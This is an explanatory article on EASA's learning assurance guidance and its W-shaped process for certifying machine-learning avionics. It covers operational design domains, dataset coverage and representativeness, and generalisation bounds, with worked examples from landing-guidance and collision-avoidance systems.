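# EASA's learning assurance and the W-shaped development process for machine learning in aviation

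## Why software learned from data needs a different assurance process

Learning assurance is a method for gaining confidence in aviation software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from written requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the European Union, developed it for machine learning, particularly neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The method's steps form a W, extending the V-shaped process that avionics companies follow for conventional software. They run from the conditions in which a system must work, through its data and training, to its installation on aircraft hardware. EASA has published the method as guidance and proposed related rules, but as of December 2026 no generally applicable aviation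 rule requires anyone to follow it.

### How conventional development assurance works

Development assurance is the planned, documented work that gives confidence that a developer has found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. Aviation relies on it because nobody can directly measure software's reliability to the standard that flying demands. On a large aeroplane, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the code gives the same wrong output whenever the same conditions arise, so a long period without failure may only mean that those conditions have not come up. Regulators therefore look at how the developer built the software.

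The standard for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The developer starts from what the system must do and breaks this down into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Engineers then test in the opposite order, checking the code against the low-level requirements, the integrated software against the high-level ones, and the finished system against the requirements for the aircraft function. These steps form a V when drawn with the most detailed work at the bottom.

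Traceability connects the two arms. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace every line of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement is a warning sign because it may do something nobody asked for. Structural coverage checks the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code executed. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

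The assurance level determines how much of this work a developer must do. Safety engineers set the level according to how severe the effect on the aircraft would be if the item failed or gave a wrong output.

| Assurance level | Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Structural coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | Every condition within a decision shown to affect the outcome on its own |
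| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much heavier crew workload | Every statement executed |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | None |

DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. None apply at level E, which is for items whose failure has no effect on safety.

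### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose engineers want a warning when an engine bearing starts to wear. They could write a rule that warns the crew if vibration exceeds 4.0 units while the shaft turns faster than 2,000 revolutions a minute. The code is one decision with two comparisons, and both numbers trace to the requirement. Three tests meet even the level A coverage criterion: one with both comparisons true, one with only the vibration too low, and one with only the speed too low. A few more tests, just above and below each threshold, would catch a wrong number or a wrong sign. A reviewer can work out on paper what the code will do with any reading.

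Or they could train a classifier. They collect thousands of vibration recordings, each of 1,000 readings, and label each one "healthy" or "worn" after a mechanic has inspected the bearing. A small network then turns a recording x into a score:

score = s(v · max(0, Wx + b) + c)

Here W is a table of 64 × 1,000 weights, b and v are lists of 64 numbers each, and c is a single number. The max operation sets negative values to zero, and s maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The software warns the crew if the score passes 0.5. Training sets all 64,129 numbers by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels.

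None of those numbers traces to its own requirement. Together they implement the requirement to detect worn bearings, so a reviewer who sees that one weight equals −0.082 cannot tell whether it is right. DO-178C's provisions for tables of data that software loads do not solve this problem, because an engineer can verify such a table only by knowing what each value should be, and nobody knows that for a trained network's weights.

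Structural coverage becomes easy to reach but provides little evidence about behaviour. The code that evaluates the formula is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and one recording runs practically every line. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would barely change the coverage from that test, although the classifier's output would be no better than chance.

The dataset becomes part of the specification, because "worn" now means whatever distinguishes the recordings with that label from the others. If most of the worn bearings came from aircraft in a cold climate, the network may learn to recognize the vibration of cold oil. It would then do well on recordings from the same fleet but miss worn bearings in the tropics. A code review would not find this fault, because the code would be correct and the fault would lie in the choice of recordings.

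EASA (2026) similarly says in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that developers may find it hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through the flow-down of requirements, and that its performance depends heavily on data. Better requirements would help only up to a point. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, as a way to approximate a function that is too complex to implement easily. If engineers could fully specify how to recognise a runway from pixels, they would have much less need to train a network to do it.

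### EASA's definition and its levels of AI

EASA's current definition of learning assurance comes from *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024 and still the latest final edition. Learning assurance is all the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. As a result, the machine-learning part of the system should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is a model's ability to perform adequately on data it was not trained on. Robustness is its ability to keep performing adequately when inputs are disturbed, unusual or hostile.

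The wording about errors closely follows development assurance, but the stated level of performance is a change. The threshold rule either meets its requirement or does not, whereas the classifier is expected to be wrong some of the time. The applicant (the company seeking approval) therefore has to state an acceptable error rate and show that the model stays within it.

EASA applies the definition to what it calls the AI/ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software that contains the model and the data processing before and after it. Learning assurance is one part of AI assurance, which also covers explainability for developers and investigators and the recording of data in operation. EASA accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and it has a separate set of measures for the remaining risk. Issue 02 deals mainly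 with supervised learning but includes a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data.

A different scale grades AI by how much authority passes from the person to the machine:

- At Level 1 the system assists, and a person takes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it fully, can override it at any time and remains accountable.
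- At Level 3, or advanced automation, the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or with nobody involved (3B).

In the 2026 conference paper, EASA also lists a Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. These levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on how severe a failure would be. A Level 1 system that only gives advice could still need a demanding assurance level if a pilot who trusted wrong advice might endanger the aircraft.

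### The W, step by step

The W has nine steps, which both EASA and Cima and colleagues set out in the same order.

1. Requirements management: the applicant writes and validates the requirements for the constituent, including its operational design domain (the range of conditions it must handle) and the qualities its data must have.
2. Data management: the team collects, labels and processes the data and prepares separate training, validation and test sets.
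3. Learning process management: before training starts, the team chooses the candidate types of model, the performance metrics, and the software and hardware on which training will run.
4. Model training: the team trains candidates on the training set and compares them on the validation set until it has a best-performing model.
5. Learning process verification: engineers evaluate that single trained model on the test set and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
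6. Model implementation: engineers convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the operational hardware.
7. Inference model verification and integration: they check that the conversion has preserved the model's properties, measure such things as execution time and memory use, and test the model inside the constituent.
8. Independent verification of data and learning: the applicant confirms that the data met their requirements and covered the whole operational design domain, and that the earlier verification was complete.
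9. Requirements verification: the applicant checks every requirement for the constituent once it is part of the full system.

Training is at the bottom of the left-hand V, and implementation is at the bottom of the right-hand V. The two Vs meet at step 5, where the applicant has a model that works on the development computers but has not yet shown that it works on the aircraft's computers.

Step 8 serves much of the purpose that structural coverage serves under DO-178C. EASA intends it to provide confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, but the applicant must cover the space of operating conditions rather than the structure of the code. The test data should span the whole operational design domain, and the performance evaluation should cover every pair of its parameters, such as rain with low sun. Covering every pair is demanding when the domain has dozens of parameters, and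 it could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

Much of the conventional process still applies. Requirements management and requirements verification, at the two upper tips of the W, follow aviation's existing methods for developing systems, although some of the requirements, such as those for data, are of a new kind. EASA draws a dotted line across the W below these steps to mark where learning assurance proper begins. Below the line, EASA expects existing software guidance to suffice for the part of step 6 that turns the inference model into working software, perhaps with additions on matters such as memory management. Parts of the system without machine learning go through an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

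Applicants should expect to go through the W more than once. When a network fails a test, engineers can't correct the lines of code responsible, as a programmer usually can. They have to return to an earlier step, where they may need to collect more recordings from the tropics, improve the labels, choose another type of model, or narrow the operational design domain. If compressing a model to fit the aircraft's computer changes its behaviour, EASA wants the change to go back through the learning steps. Because steps may need repeating, step 8 can begin early, but the applicant can finish verifying the data only after the inference model has passed its own verification on the target hardware. However, Cima and colleagues warn that careless reuse of the test set during these repetitions can invalidate the guarantees about unseen data.

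### From the 2020 roadmap to the Concept Paper

EASA introduced learning assurance as a building block of trustworthy AI in its first AI Roadmap, published in February 2020. The W-shaped process appeared in March 2020 in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a joint report from EASA's ten-month project with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight-control software. EASA called the report a first major step in defining the process, and noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and one use case, a camera-based landing guidance system.

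A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, addressed questions the first had left open: how to move a model onto aircraft hardware without losing its performance guarantees, what explainability can contribute, and how to treat a network in a safety assessment. Its use case was the visual detection of other aircraft. In their report on the project, reissued by EASA and Daedalean in January 2024 with an added appendix on graphics processors, Cima and colleagues conclude that the two projects together investigated every step of the W. They also mention successful trials of the W on other aviation applications. Those trials matter because the W began as the joint work of a regulator and a likely applicant, since Daedalean was itself working towards certification of machine-learning avionics.

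EASA incorporated the results into its Concept Paper. It released a draft for consultation in April 2021 and published Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, that December. Issue 02 extended the guidance to Level 2 in March 2024.

### What is binding in December 2026

Issue 02 is guidance that offers a first set of usable objectives. EASA states that these are not yet definitive or detailed, and it does not guarantee that following them will lead to approval. It expects to draw the means of meeting them partly from industry standards, including ED-324, and for now it accepts machine learning only in less critical functions. The guidance can still become binding on a particular project through a special condition, which EASA can impose on a product when existing certification specifications do not cover a novel feature. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap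 2.0 that certification projects were already applying its concept papers this way.

Proposed Issue 03 has even less standing. EASA (2026) released it in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit logic and knowledge instead of data).

EASA is developing rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02 and has four parts: a general framework, generic guidance to accompany it, rule changes for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act singles out, and rule changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The first product is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, which EASA presents as detailed specifications on AI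 trustworthiness in response to the Act.

Article 108 of the *EU AI Act* amends the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation. When the European Commission adopts implementing acts about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". These requirements include risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The duty falls on the Commission, so the requirements will affect avionics companies only once aviation rules include them. A later regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the same provisions. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* treats its change to aviation as a technical correction.

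Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual domains. No announcement of either had surfaced by early December. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on the generic specifications for 2027, with the domain rules following in 2027 and 2028. Consultation on the first domain rules is due to start in 2026, so EASA would have to publish the second proposal by the end of December to stay on schedule.

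## Defining the operating conditions and building the datasets

Under Issue 02, before collecting any data, the applicant writes down the conditions in which the system will have to work, because later decisions about what to collect, how to split it and whether there is enough all depend on that description.

### From the operational domain to the operational design domain

The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system. Aviation companies already record the conditions a product is meant for, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for machine learning and not detailed enough to guide the choice of data. It therefore adds an operational design domain (ODD) for the AI/ML constituent alone. Under Objective DA-03, the applicant should define the ODD's parameters and trace each one to its counterpart in the OD, if there is one.

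EASA's worked example is Daedalean's visual landing guidance system. The system uses a camera on the nose of a general aviation aircraft to detect hard-surfaced runways in daylight and good visibility, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the intended glide path. The main OD parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least the brightness and contrast of the camera's image.

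EASA gives no numerical ranges for these parameters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical ODD parameters for two experimental systems at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Both use neural networks to advise a pilot on avoiding another aircraft, the "intruder", one by climbing or descending and the other by turning.

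| Parameter | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −2,800 to 2,800 ft | – |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | – |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 0 | – |
| Distance to intruder | – | 0 to 56,000 ft |
| Bearing of intruder | – | −180° to 180° |
| Relative heading | – | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | – | 865 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | – | 845 to 868 ft/s |
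| Time to closest approach | 0 to 40 s | 0 to 55 s |

The narrow ranges matter as much as the wide ones because they limit which encounters the evidence covers. A speed of 865 ft/s is about 512 knots, so evidence for this ODD would not cover an encounter with a light aircraft flying at 120 knots. The DLR team adapted the ranges to its earlier simulations to demonstrate a method, but an applicant would have to justify them.

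A parameter's range can be narrower in the ODD than in the OD, for instance if the aircraft may fly in worse weather than the model performs well enough in. In exceptional cases it can be wider, because training on conditions beyond the OD's limits may improve performance near them. The range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

EASA does not prescribe a method for deriving the ODD from the OD. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose one that starts from the users and their tasks, defines the OD, breaks the system down into functions, and then derives the ODD. When they applied it to collision avoidance, they obtained a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. Competent teams can therefore arrive at different parameter lists for the same function, and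 every coverage figure depends on the list.

EASA also wants the applicant to sort out the unusual data while refining the ODD. In the landing example, the categories would look roughly like this:

- An edge case has a rare value of one parameter, such as a sun just above the horizon.
- A corner case combines rare values of two or more parameters, such as a low sun and an approach far to one side of the runway. Some corner cases are physically impossible, and the applicant should identify those too.
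- An outlier lies outside the ODD, such as an image taken at night.
- A novelty is a kind of input that the data did not contain before, such as an unfamiliar style of runway marking. It may show that the ODD needs another parameter.
- An inlier, in the statistical sense, is a wrong value that looks normal, such as a recorded altitude of 900 feet when the aircraft was at 1,200. A range check will not catch it.

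### Writing the data quality requirements

Alongside the ODD, EASA asks for data quality requirements (DQRs) in Objective DA-04. They cover the data's relevance, accuracy, resolution, format and origin, the labelling process, and protection against corruption in storage or transmission. They also specify how complete, representative and independent of one another the datasets must be. EASA uses ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data, as the starting point.

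Some of these requirements limit what the applicant can later claim. People label the landing images by marking the four corners of the runway, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from the corners it detects. If the labels are off by three pixels, testing against them can't show that the model is accurate to within one pixel.

EASA expects stricter DQRs at higher assurance levels. For a low-criticality application, it might accept some overlap between the test data and the data used in development. The landing project's reports never explicitly captured a full set of DQRs, though EASA notes that doing so would be a central part of a real assessment.

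### Collecting, labelling and preparing the data

The applicant can collect its own data, buy it or use public sources, provided the data fit the ODD and meet the DQRs. Daedalean used the same image source for data collection as for operation, since a different camera could introduce bias. Several people labelled and checked the images independently. Reviewers inspected the labels by hand under ISO 2859-1, a standard for judging a batch from a sample, and compared them with other data sources.

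Engineers can unintentionally remove difficult cases while preparing data. EASA's list of possible operations includes two that are routine in data science: filling in missing values, often with the average, and capping or deleting outliers. But if a sensor tends to drop out in heavy rain, filling the gaps with averages makes the rain look like ordinary weather, and deleting the affected records removes the rain from the dataset. EASA therefore asks the applicant to check the DQRs again after each transformation, and to be able to trace every prepared data point back to its source and reproduce each step. Under Objective DA-05, if engineers adjust the contrast of the training images, the software on the aircraft may have to make the same adjustment in flight.

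Where real data are missing, engineers can rotate, flip or crop existing images, or generate synthetic data from simulators and other models. EASA says the test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which learn to reproduce the results of a detailed simulation, so that simulation can supply all their data.

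### Splitting the data

Under Objective DM-06, the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The model is likely to perform better on the training and validation sets than on new data, because both sets influence the final model. A fair estimate of its performance on new data therefore requires a test set that played no part in training or selecting it.

For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. With video, that is not enough. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second during a one-minute approach, and a program randomly assigns 80% of the 600 frames to training and 10% each to validation and testing. No frame appears in more than one set, but for each test frame, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that the frame a tenth of a second before it or the one a tenth of a second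 after it is in the training set. A network that had memorised this runway, with its particular trees and hangars, would score well on the test set.

Daedalean split its data by runway and landing so that the validation and test sets would not contain only runways from the training set. Separate groups created the test set and the development sets, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase.

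A data leak can be detected by a drop in accuracy on runways the model has never seen. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a video of eight landings in Florida, with captions that mark some runways as "trained" and others as "untrained". Comparing the two groups is the right approach, but eight landings are far too few to measure a difference.

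Splitting the data can also introduce bias. If all the hazy approaches took place on one day and the team put that day's images in the training set, the test score would not measure performance in haze. Comparing the weather across the three sets would reveal the problem. A bias that all three sets share, like the cold-climate recordings in the bearing example, is harder to find because it does not appear as a difference between them.

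### Completeness and representativeness

EASA asks that each dataset be complete, meaning that it covers every part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that conditions appear in it in the same proportions as in operation. If 10,000 landing images are divided equally among five levels of brightness, the set is complete for brightness, but it is not representative if 90% of real landings happen at one of those levels. A set that matched the real proportions might contain very few images at the rarest level. An applicant may therefore need both kinds of set, or at least separate results for the overall error rate, weighted by how often each condition occurs in operation, and the error rate in each region of the ODD.

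To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting the data points in every combination of bins. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With five bins each, the eight parameters that EASA names for the landing system would give 390,625 combinations, and ten parameters would give 9,765,625.

Pairwise coverage, which EASA asks for in the performance evaluation, requires far fewer images. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each image has a value for all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations, which means a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. For the test data's coverage of the whole ODD, EASA specifies only "the necessary level of completeness" and leaves the applicant to argue what is necessary.

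Forty images could cover every pair of values, but they would leave most combinations of three untested. There are 15,000 such combinations and each image covers 120, so at least 10,200, or 68%, would be missing. The images might show low sun with a wet runway, a wet runway with a steep approach, and a steep approach with low sun, but never all three together. If glare from the wet surface hides the runway's edges only when all three conditions occur together, testing with these images would not reveal the problem.

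EASA lists standard statistical tests for checking whether a dataset is representative, including the chi-squared test, which compares the number of data points in each bin with the number expected. Stefani and colleagues found that this test did not work on their 1.97 million rows of simulation data. Its statistic grows with the size of the dataset, so multiplying every count by 100 makes it 100 times larger even though the proportions stay the same. The test rejected even a parameter whose values were almost perfectly uniform, as they should have been.

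They used two measures instead. Cramér's V divides the chi-squared statistic by the number of data points and takes the square root. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up P × log(P/Q) over the bins, where P is the bin's expected share of the data and Q is its actual share. A bin that should hold 10% of the data but holds 1% adds about 0.23.

The relative altitudes in the vertical system filled 89.65% of their bins, but most were within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much wider. The divergence was 1.04, above the team's failure threshold of 0.5. Cramér's V for the same data was 0.17, which is "good" on the team's scale. An applicant who chose the measure after seeing the results could choose whether to pass or fail, which is why EASA's advice to set the criteria for choosing a technique beforehand matters. The verdict also depends on the target, which DLR based on expert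 judgement rather than records of real encounters.

### Coverage when the domain has many dimensions

A companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), presents a method meant to make full coverage of all parameter combinations practical. The method first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, and then works out how the remaining parameters depend on one another. Next, it removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, divides the rest into bins, and lists the empty bins, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

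The test case was a version of the vertical collision-avoidance system with five variables. Its bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. The team fixed the intruder's vertical rate and left out the previous advisory, which reduced the number to 192,000. Physical limits reduced it further. With a maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet a minute and a near-collision threshold of 100 feet, the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict in τ seconds is

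h(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, differences above about 633 feet no longer matter. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer than before. The same 1.97 million rows of available data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a large dataset can still miss most combinations.

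The paper presents the 60% reduction as safe because it discards no safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful for aircraft moving apart, since a wrong instruction to climb could turn such an encounter into a conflict, and a test set without these cases would not reveal the error. Most of the total reduction came from fixing two variables, which an applicant could do only if intruders actually flew level. The study also did not test merging parameters, the step larger domains would depend on most. With three variables left to vary, it is a proof of concept, as the team acknowledges. The team also points out that a single data point counts as covering a combination, even if the model gives the wrong answer there.

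### What the MLEAP project tried

Bins are of limited use for images and speech because many of their important features have no convenient scale. EASA observes that nobody could list every possible background in a picture. It commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) partly to find methods for such data. Three French organisations carried it out: the national testing laboratory LNE, the risk consultancy Airbus Protect, and Numalis, which makes software for checking AI systems. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money, according to slides from EASA (2024). One of its three tasks dealt with data, and the others with generalisation and robustness.

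The data team reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, then tried the promising ones on simple public datasets before moving to aviation. The simple sets included 60,000 pictures of clothing and 50,000 heartbeat recordings. The aviation cases were speech-to-text for air traffic control, the detection of dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Issue 02 describes four of the methods from the project's interim report:

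| Method | What engineers do with it | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for gaps and clusters | Data with many dimensions |
| Graph-based analysis | Follow combinations of features through a tree to find over- and under-represented ones | Tables with few features |
| Entropy-based analysis | Find regions so complex that they probably need more examples | Any type, with care over what to measure |
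| Sample-wise similarity | Compare one set with another, such as training with test | Pairs of datasets |

The MLEAP Consortium says in its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), that it obtained results for tables and images and dismissed few methods. Its attempts with speech, which used numerical summaries of the recordings, gave nothing helpful. No method measured completeness or representativeness directly, none was sufficient alone, and all needed expert interpretation. The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to correct them afterwards. These methods help applicants investigate a dataset but do not provide a pass/fail test.

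### Conditions that nobody listed

A more basic weakness of every coverage figure so far is that it includes only the parameters someone thought to list. A 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 values, while the landing example has eight parameters. A dataset could cover every combination of those eight and still contain no images of a runway closed for resurfacing. Even listed conditions can be missed if they are rare. If one landing in 10,000 involves a particular hazard, there is about a 90% chance that a campaign of 1,000 landings will not include it.

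EASA's main safeguard is expert review. Objective DA-07 asks specialists in both the aircraft system and the machine-learning constituent to check the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies. Experienced pilots would probably think of the closed runway, but they are less likely to foresee how conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that many such relationships, particularly those involving weather, are almost impossible to specify in advance, and that ODDs written by experts are often incomplete as a result.

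Synthetic data can supply any number of examples of a rare condition once someone has identified it, but they are less useful for finding conditions that everyone has missed. A simulator can produce thousands of approaches in low sun over wet tarmac. However, it will reproduce the glare only as well as its programmers modelled it, and a network may learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulation.

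Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from data instead. Their method places a smooth bump, with a height of 1, around each recorded operating condition. A new condition x gets a value αᵢ(x) from each bump, which falls towards zero with distance, and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Two bumps that each contribute 0.5 give a total of 0.75. The condition belongs to the ODD if the total reaches a set threshold, and the method shrinks bumps until known examples from outside the ODD fall below that threshold. This can capture relationships between parameters that an expert would miss, and it cautiously leaves out regions far from any data. But it works only with the recorded parameters. It also weakens the completeness check, because the data will appear to fill a boundary that the applicant has drawn around it. The applicant would therefore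 need separate evidence that the boundary matches the conditions the aircraft will meet.

Once the system is in service, EASA wants the constituent's requirements to include monitoring of the ODD and detection of unfamiliar inputs. The landing system switches off its guidance when it detects such an input or estimates that its own uncertainty is high. Engineers can also compare its outputs with satellite positioning or a radio landing system, and record disagreements for later study. Monitoring could uncover conditions that nobody listed, but only after an aircraft has encountered them, and only if the monitoring detects them. For example, a monitor that checked only brightness and contrast would accept a sharp, well-lit picture of a closed runway.

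## Training the model and showing that it works on unseen data

Once the datasets are ready, Issue 02 sets 15 learning-management objectives for training and testing the model.

| Stage | Objectives | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | LM-01 to LM-04 | Describes the model's structure, sets requirements for training, qualifies the training environment and provides generalisation bounds |
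| During training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Records the results, assesses any later compression of the model, balances bias against variance and shows that training is reproducible |
| After training | LM-08 to LM-14 | Checks bias and variance, performance on the test set, each requirement, stability, robustness and the generalisation bounds |
| Before installation | LM-15 | Describes the final model for the engineers who will implement it |

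### Choosing the model and recording its training

Under LM-02, the applicant decides in advance which family of models and which training algorithm to use, how to set the starting weights, and what performance to expect on each dataset. The applicant also explains how the loss function, the number that training reduces, relates to the performance metrics. The two can diverge, for example when the loss weights every mistake equally and so counts a missed worn bearing as no worse than a false alarm. The applicant should confirm that the model cannot keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do.

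LM-03 concerns the computers and software used for training. For example, an applicant that relies on a software library to calculate error rates has to show that the library is fit for that purpose.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, list what a team needs to keep to repeat a training run: the data and labels, the model's structure and settings, the starting and final weights, the random seeds, the logs, and the exact versions of hardware and software. They argue that approval strictly requires only the finished model and a "certification set" of test data that developers never see, since these are enough to check performance. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous flight.

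EASA also asks for evidence that training is reproducible (LM-07) and for an analysis of what happens when engineers replace some data points, add labelling errors or change the random starting weights (LM-11). A good test score is valid however the model was trained, but if tiny changes in the data produce models that fail on different inputs, the chosen model's behaviour between the test cases probably depends partly on chance.

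LM-07 also covers bias and variance. Bias here is the error that remains because a type of model is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the trained model depends on the particular examples it received. Using a single vibration threshold to detect worn bearings would have high bias. A network with 64,129 adjustable numbers, trained on 500 recordings, could have high variance. Engineers can estimate variance by dividing the recordings into five parts, training five models that each leave out a different part, and comparing the results. EASA allows an applicant to choose a simpler model with more bias if it still meets the performance requirements, because it may generalise better and is usually easier to explain.

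EASA suggests a weaker check for LM-08. It measures bias as the mean of the errors on the training data and variance as the statistical variance of those errors, so a network that had memorised every training example would score zero on both.

### What Objective LM-04 asks for

LM-04 is one sentence long: the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error to expect in operation, together with the probability that the limit holds. In EASA's notation, the applicant shows that

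P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap it will tolerate and δ is the chance of being wrong. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a model that makes errors on 2% of cases in development should make them on less than 3% in operation. The remaining one-in-a-thousand chance is that the team happened to draw a misleading dataset. EASA leaves the applicant to choose and justify both numbers. Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the bound against the test set.

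### Bounds from a test set

The simplest bound treats the trained model as fixed and uses only the test results. Each test case counts as 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the test error is the average of n zeros and ones. If the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as operation, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is too optimistic:

P(true error − test error ≥ e) ≤ exp(−2ne²)

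Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(1/δ) / (2e²). At 99.9% confidence, a margin of 0.01 needs about 34,500 test cases, and a margin of 0.001 needs about 3.45 million. The formula does not include the size of the network, so a model with a billion weights needs no more test cases than one with a hundred.

However, the team must freeze the model before looking at the test results. If a team tests 100 finished candidates and picks the best, it has 100 chances of being misled, and the number of cases needed for the same margin rises to about 57,600. Even that correction fails if engineers study the test errors and retrain the model to remove them, so EASA warns that another round of training may require a new, independent test set.

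### Bounds from the model's capacity

Another kind of bound uses the training data instead of a separate test set. Because a model can memorise its training data, this bound depends on how flexible the family of models is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A straight line can separate three suitably placed points on a page into any two groups, but it cannot do this for any four points, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3.

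EASA gives this bound for a VC dimension d and N training examples:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

If d and N are both one million, the formula gives 0.83, so a model with no training errors could be wrong 83% of the time in operation. A common textbook version adds 1 to the first logarithm and gives 1.30, which sets no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The applicant would need about 124 billion training examples to bring EASA's version down to 0.01, compared with the 34,500 test cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

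EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. It hopes for tighter bounds in the foreseeable future and, for now, points applicants to bounds based on the test set.

One task of the MLEAP project was to look for those sharper bounds. The team compared several on miniature models and small datasets, then applied them to its aviation cases. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the project's final report, that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which gives confidence that performance on the test set will persist. For deep networks the results were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across types of network, so a conclusion drawn with one method may not apply to another. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a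 network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant that used them to choose between models could pick the worse one.

The project also found that a model with good average accuracy can still make important errors. Its target for detecting aircraft damage was 95% accuracy, and Galibert and colleagues stress the need to examine how the remaining 5%, the errors, are distributed. If most of them were missed lightning strikes, the detector would be much less useful than its score suggests.

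### Rare failures and repeated video frames

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more test cases than necessary when failures are very rare. Using it to show that a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 150 million cases. If the model never fails in the test, a more direct calculation can be used. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure. With p = 0.0001, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 cases, so 30,000 independent successes support the claim. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 cases.

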